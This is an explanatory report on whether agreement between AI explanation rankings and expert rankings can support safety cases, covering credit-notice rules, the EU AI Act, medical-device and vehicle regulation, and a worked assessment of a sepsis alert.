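A hospital might use an alert that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The overall claim in the alert's safety case might be that it is acceptably safe for prompting staff to re-examine adult patients on the wards of that one hospital, where a doctor decides on treatment. An alert that started antibiotics by itself would need a different safety case.

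| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What an agreement score adds |
|---|---|---|
| The alert finds sepsis early, without too many false alarms | Results for this hospital's patients | Nothing |
| The explanation describes the model | Removal and randomisation tests | Nothing |
| The model does not rely on shortcuts | Edited records, tests at new hospitals | A low score is a reason to look for a fault |
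| Staff understand the display | Tests with the staff who will use it | Mismatches show which inputs the display needs to clarify |
| Staff make better decisions, even when the alert is wrong | A user study that includes wrong alerts | Nothing |
| The hospital will notice if the alert gets worse | A monitoring plan and a way to switch it off | Nothing |

The score can help find shortcuts only if the second claim holds. The individual mismatches are more useful than the score for designing the display. For example, if the model relies on kidney function but doctors never mention it, the designers can add a line explaining why kidney function matters.

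Alattal and colleagues describe a larger role for explanations, which is to let assessors directly check requirements that are hard to write down in advance, such as that a model should have sound clinical reasons. In their account, explanations do this by showing that predictions rest on reliable clinical variables and fit clinical knowledge. This is a good argument for having clinicians review explanations that have already passed faithfulness tests. But reviewers would also have approved the explanation for the confident false alarm from Alattal and colleagues' network, because its reasons were clinically valid. The regulators in the group also suggested that a model drawing on a wider range of inputs than clinicians do could complement clinicians' judgement, and they did not treat every mismatch as a fault.

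### Credit: the reasons the lender actually used

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any principal reason. The lender must disclose a factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

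This requirement is close to the opposite of requiring agreement with experts. The hypothetical lender whose formula relied mainly on postcode could not comply by citing missed payments and omitting postcode, even though credit experts would find that notice more sensible. Nor can a lender simply tick the closest reason on a sample form, according to a copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026. The duty to make the notice understandable is weaker, since a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

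The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people at or just above the pass mark, and another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for length of residence and 30 for savings. If people at or just above the pass mark average 35 and 38, residence has the larger shortfall, 15 points against 8. If all applicants average 36 and 50, savings has the larger shortfall, 20 points against 16. The two rankings would get different agreement scores, even though the commentary accepts both methods.

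The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on these notices as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Circular 2022-03, which WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* summarises, confirmed that the duty applies even when a lender uses a "black-box" model. Circular 2023-03 covered sample forms. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the regulation in place. A further rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but the three major changes described in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the reasons for a refusal.

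EU law requires an explanation that is both true and understandable to the applicant. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. Providing the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is similar to reporting a removal test.

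According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the ruling also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain the result of its actual profiling if that differed from the result it gave the customer. A plausible explanation of some other calculation would not comply.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles bear on explanations:

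- Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* sets out.
- Article 14 concerns human oversight. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias and override the system.
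- Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

An explanation ranking could help a provider meet Articles 13 and 14, but an agreement score would not show that the provider had met them, because it does not measure whether users interpret the output correctly. On Article 86, BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision. People can hardly do that if the explanation gives reasons the system did not use.

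*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* delayed many of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026. Credit scoring falls under the first new date and medical devices under the second, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*.

| | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Medical devices that are high-risk under product law | From 2 August 2028 | Does not apply on that basis |
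| Cars and aircraft | Indirectly, through their own sector's rules | Does not apply on that basis |

The delay does not cover Article 86, but it does cover the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how a refused borrower could use the Article 86 right before December 2027. That right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the data protection right in C-203/22 remains the firmer basis for now.

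If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. For medical devices, the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where product law gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

### Medical devices: performance and clear information

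The UK regulator, the MHRA, treats an AI system as a medical device if its purpose is medical, such as diagnosis, treatment or monitoring, so a sepsis alert would qualify. In 2021 the MHRA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Health Canada published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. They call for tests under clinically relevant conditions, clear information for users, monitoring after release, and attention to how well the clinician and the AI perform together. A user study would address the last of these.

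The same regulators added principles on transparency in 2024. They want developers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The phrase "when available" allows for devices whose logic nobody can explain. In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA likewise asks for performance results, including results for different patient groups, and recommends clear labelling.

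US law comes closest to requiring a true explanation in its conditions for exempting some software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A ranking that matches what clinicians expect but misdescribes the model would not give them that basis.

### Vehicles and aircraft: what the system does

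Vehicle rules compare how machines and people behave. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark for avoiding collisions. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Neither requires the car to rank road users as a driver would.

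EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents with physical tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Among voluntary standards, UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles.

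The 2024 machine learning guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. To be reliable, an explanation has to be faithful to the system as well as clear. The guidance also separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that a pilot needs during a flight, so a ranking that is useful to one group may not suit the other.

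The AI Act leaves most of the detail to these sectors. Under the 2026 regulation, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products such as cars and aircraft. When the Commission writes new aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

| | True account of the decision | Information a user can understand | Demonstrated performance | Agreement with experts |
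|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusal notices | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| EU ruling in C-203/22 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Implied by Article 86 | Yes | Yes, under Article 15 | No |
| US and UK device principles | When the logic is available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicle approval rules | No | Mainly on how to operate the vehicle | Yes | No |
| EASA guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

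None of these rules or guidelines sets a minimum agreement score, and one would be hard to justify at present. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, point out that researchers lack both a standard way to evaluate explanations and a known correct explanation to compare them with. They want regulators, researchers and companies to develop standard metrics that draw on human judgement and resist manipulation. An agreement threshold would be open to manipulation, since developers can train a model's explanations to match people's.

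### Requiring a readable model instead

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, such as short lists of rules or simple scoring formulas. Any explanation simpler than a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would amount to the model itself. Experts can inspect a readable model directly, as doctors did when they found the asthma rule, so they don't need an agreement score.

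In the logistic regression that Alattal and colleagues tested, for example, living in North East England was among the five strongest inputs and roughly doubled a patient's odds of a heart attack. A reviewer who sees that can ask whether it reflects real risk, poverty or the way local clinics keep records. The regulators in the group thought simpler models might be more suitable if their performance was comparable.

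Whether it is comparable depends on the alternative. The next table shows the reported results per 1,000 patients, about 140 of whom had a heart attack.

| Model | Heart-attack patients found, of 140 | False alarms, of 860 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 109 | 129 |
| Random forest | 116 | 26 |
| Neural network | 105 | 129 |

Choosing the logistic regression over the neural network would have no drawback here, and it would find four more patients. Compared with the random forest, the logistic regression would miss seven more patients and add about 100 false alarms. The records were synthetic, so these figures show the kind of trade-off to check for but not its usual size.

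The random forest also shows that readability is a matter of degree. A single decision tree is easy to follow, but the expert group found the decision paths of every tree in the forest overwhelming. A simplified chart was easier to read, but it was another summary of the model, and clinicians still thought it would take too long to use.

Defenders of complex models also reply that no short formula can interpret an X-ray from its pixels. Seth and Sankarapu add that researchers have repeatedly presented neural networks as readable by design, and others have then questioned whether the explanations were faithful. Attention weights are the best-known case. A formula that an engineer can read may also mean nothing to someone refused a loan, which is why the EU court did not accept an algorithm as an explanation.

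These replies do not justify using a complex model by default. When the data are tables of measurements, an assessor can ask the developer to train a readable model on the same data and show how much better the complex one performs. If the difference is negligible, the readable model is the better choice. It still needs the same tests of performance and of users' decisions, because a readable model may be wrong.

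### Assessing a sepsis alert with a score of 0.85

Suppose a developer submits a sepsis alert with ten inputs. Five intensive-care doctors agreed on a ranking of the inputs, and the model's average SHAP ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with theirs. The developer presents this as evidence that the alert is safe.

With ten inputs, a model's ranking can score 0.85 and still contain a large error. The doctors might rank lactate first, because its level in the blood often rises in severe sepsis. If the model's ranking put lactate fifth, moved the next four inputs up one place each and swapped two pairs of neighbours further down, the squared differences would sum to 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. The correlation would be 1 − (6 × 24)/990 ≈ 0.85.

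The assessor starts with the questions that can rule out approval, and reaches the agreement score fifth. All the answers below are invented.

| Question | Answer for this alert | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What happens when the alert fires? | A nurse re-examines the patient and a doctor decides on treatment | Automatic treatment would need a new safety case |
| 2. Does it find patients in time? | It fires for 130 of 1,000 patients and finds 40 of the 50 with sepsis, but 22 of those 40 only after a doctor has ordered blood cultures | Finding most cases before staff suspect sepsis would support approval |
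| 3. Does it rely on a shortcut? | Yes. Deleting the culture order from the record cancels those 22 alerts | If the alerts remained, the order would not be the cause |
| 4. Does SHAP describe the model? | Yes. Removal tests support its ranking | If not, the developer should remove SHAP from the display and the assessor should disregard the 0.85 |
| 5. What does the agreement score add? | Little. A model-blind ranking scores 0.82, and the doctors' own rankings had an average correlation of 0.80 before they conferred | A low score would prompt another search for faults. No score would be enough for approval |
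| 6. Do staff decide better with the explanation, including when the alert is wrong? | Nobody has tested this | If staff accepted more false alerts, the hospital should leave the explanation out |
| 7. Who will notice if it gets worse? | A named doctor will review missed cases and false alarms every month | Without a plan, the hospital should not switch the alert on |

The assessor should refuse live use for now because of the second and third answers. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect a serious infection, so 22 of the alerts add little to what they know. That leaves 18 useful alerts for 50 patients with sepsis, and 90 false alarms, or five for every useful alert. The hospital could record the alert's output without showing it to staff while the developer trains a version that doesn't use the culture order.

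The agreement score could not have revealed this fault. The doctors had ranked the culture order third because patients who have one often do have sepsis. The model had learned the same association, and SHAP correctly ranked the culture order third too, so the shortcut helped raise the score.

Suppose the new version finds 33 of the 50 patients before anyone suspects sepsis, with no more false alarms, but its agreement with the doctors on the remaining inputs is only 0.70. The assessor should prefer it to the first version. Because the score is lower, the assessor should also check which inputs changed in importance and whether the model uses them soundly. If the assessor finds no fault and a user study shows that staff make better decisions with the alert, the assessor could approve the new version for the stated use.

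The approval file for the first version could report its score like this:

"The alert's average SHAP ranking of ten inputs had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with a ranking agreed by five intensive-care doctors. A ranking computed without the model had a correlation of 0.82 with the doctors' ranking. These figures measure similarity to the doctors' ranking, not the accuracy or safety of the alert."
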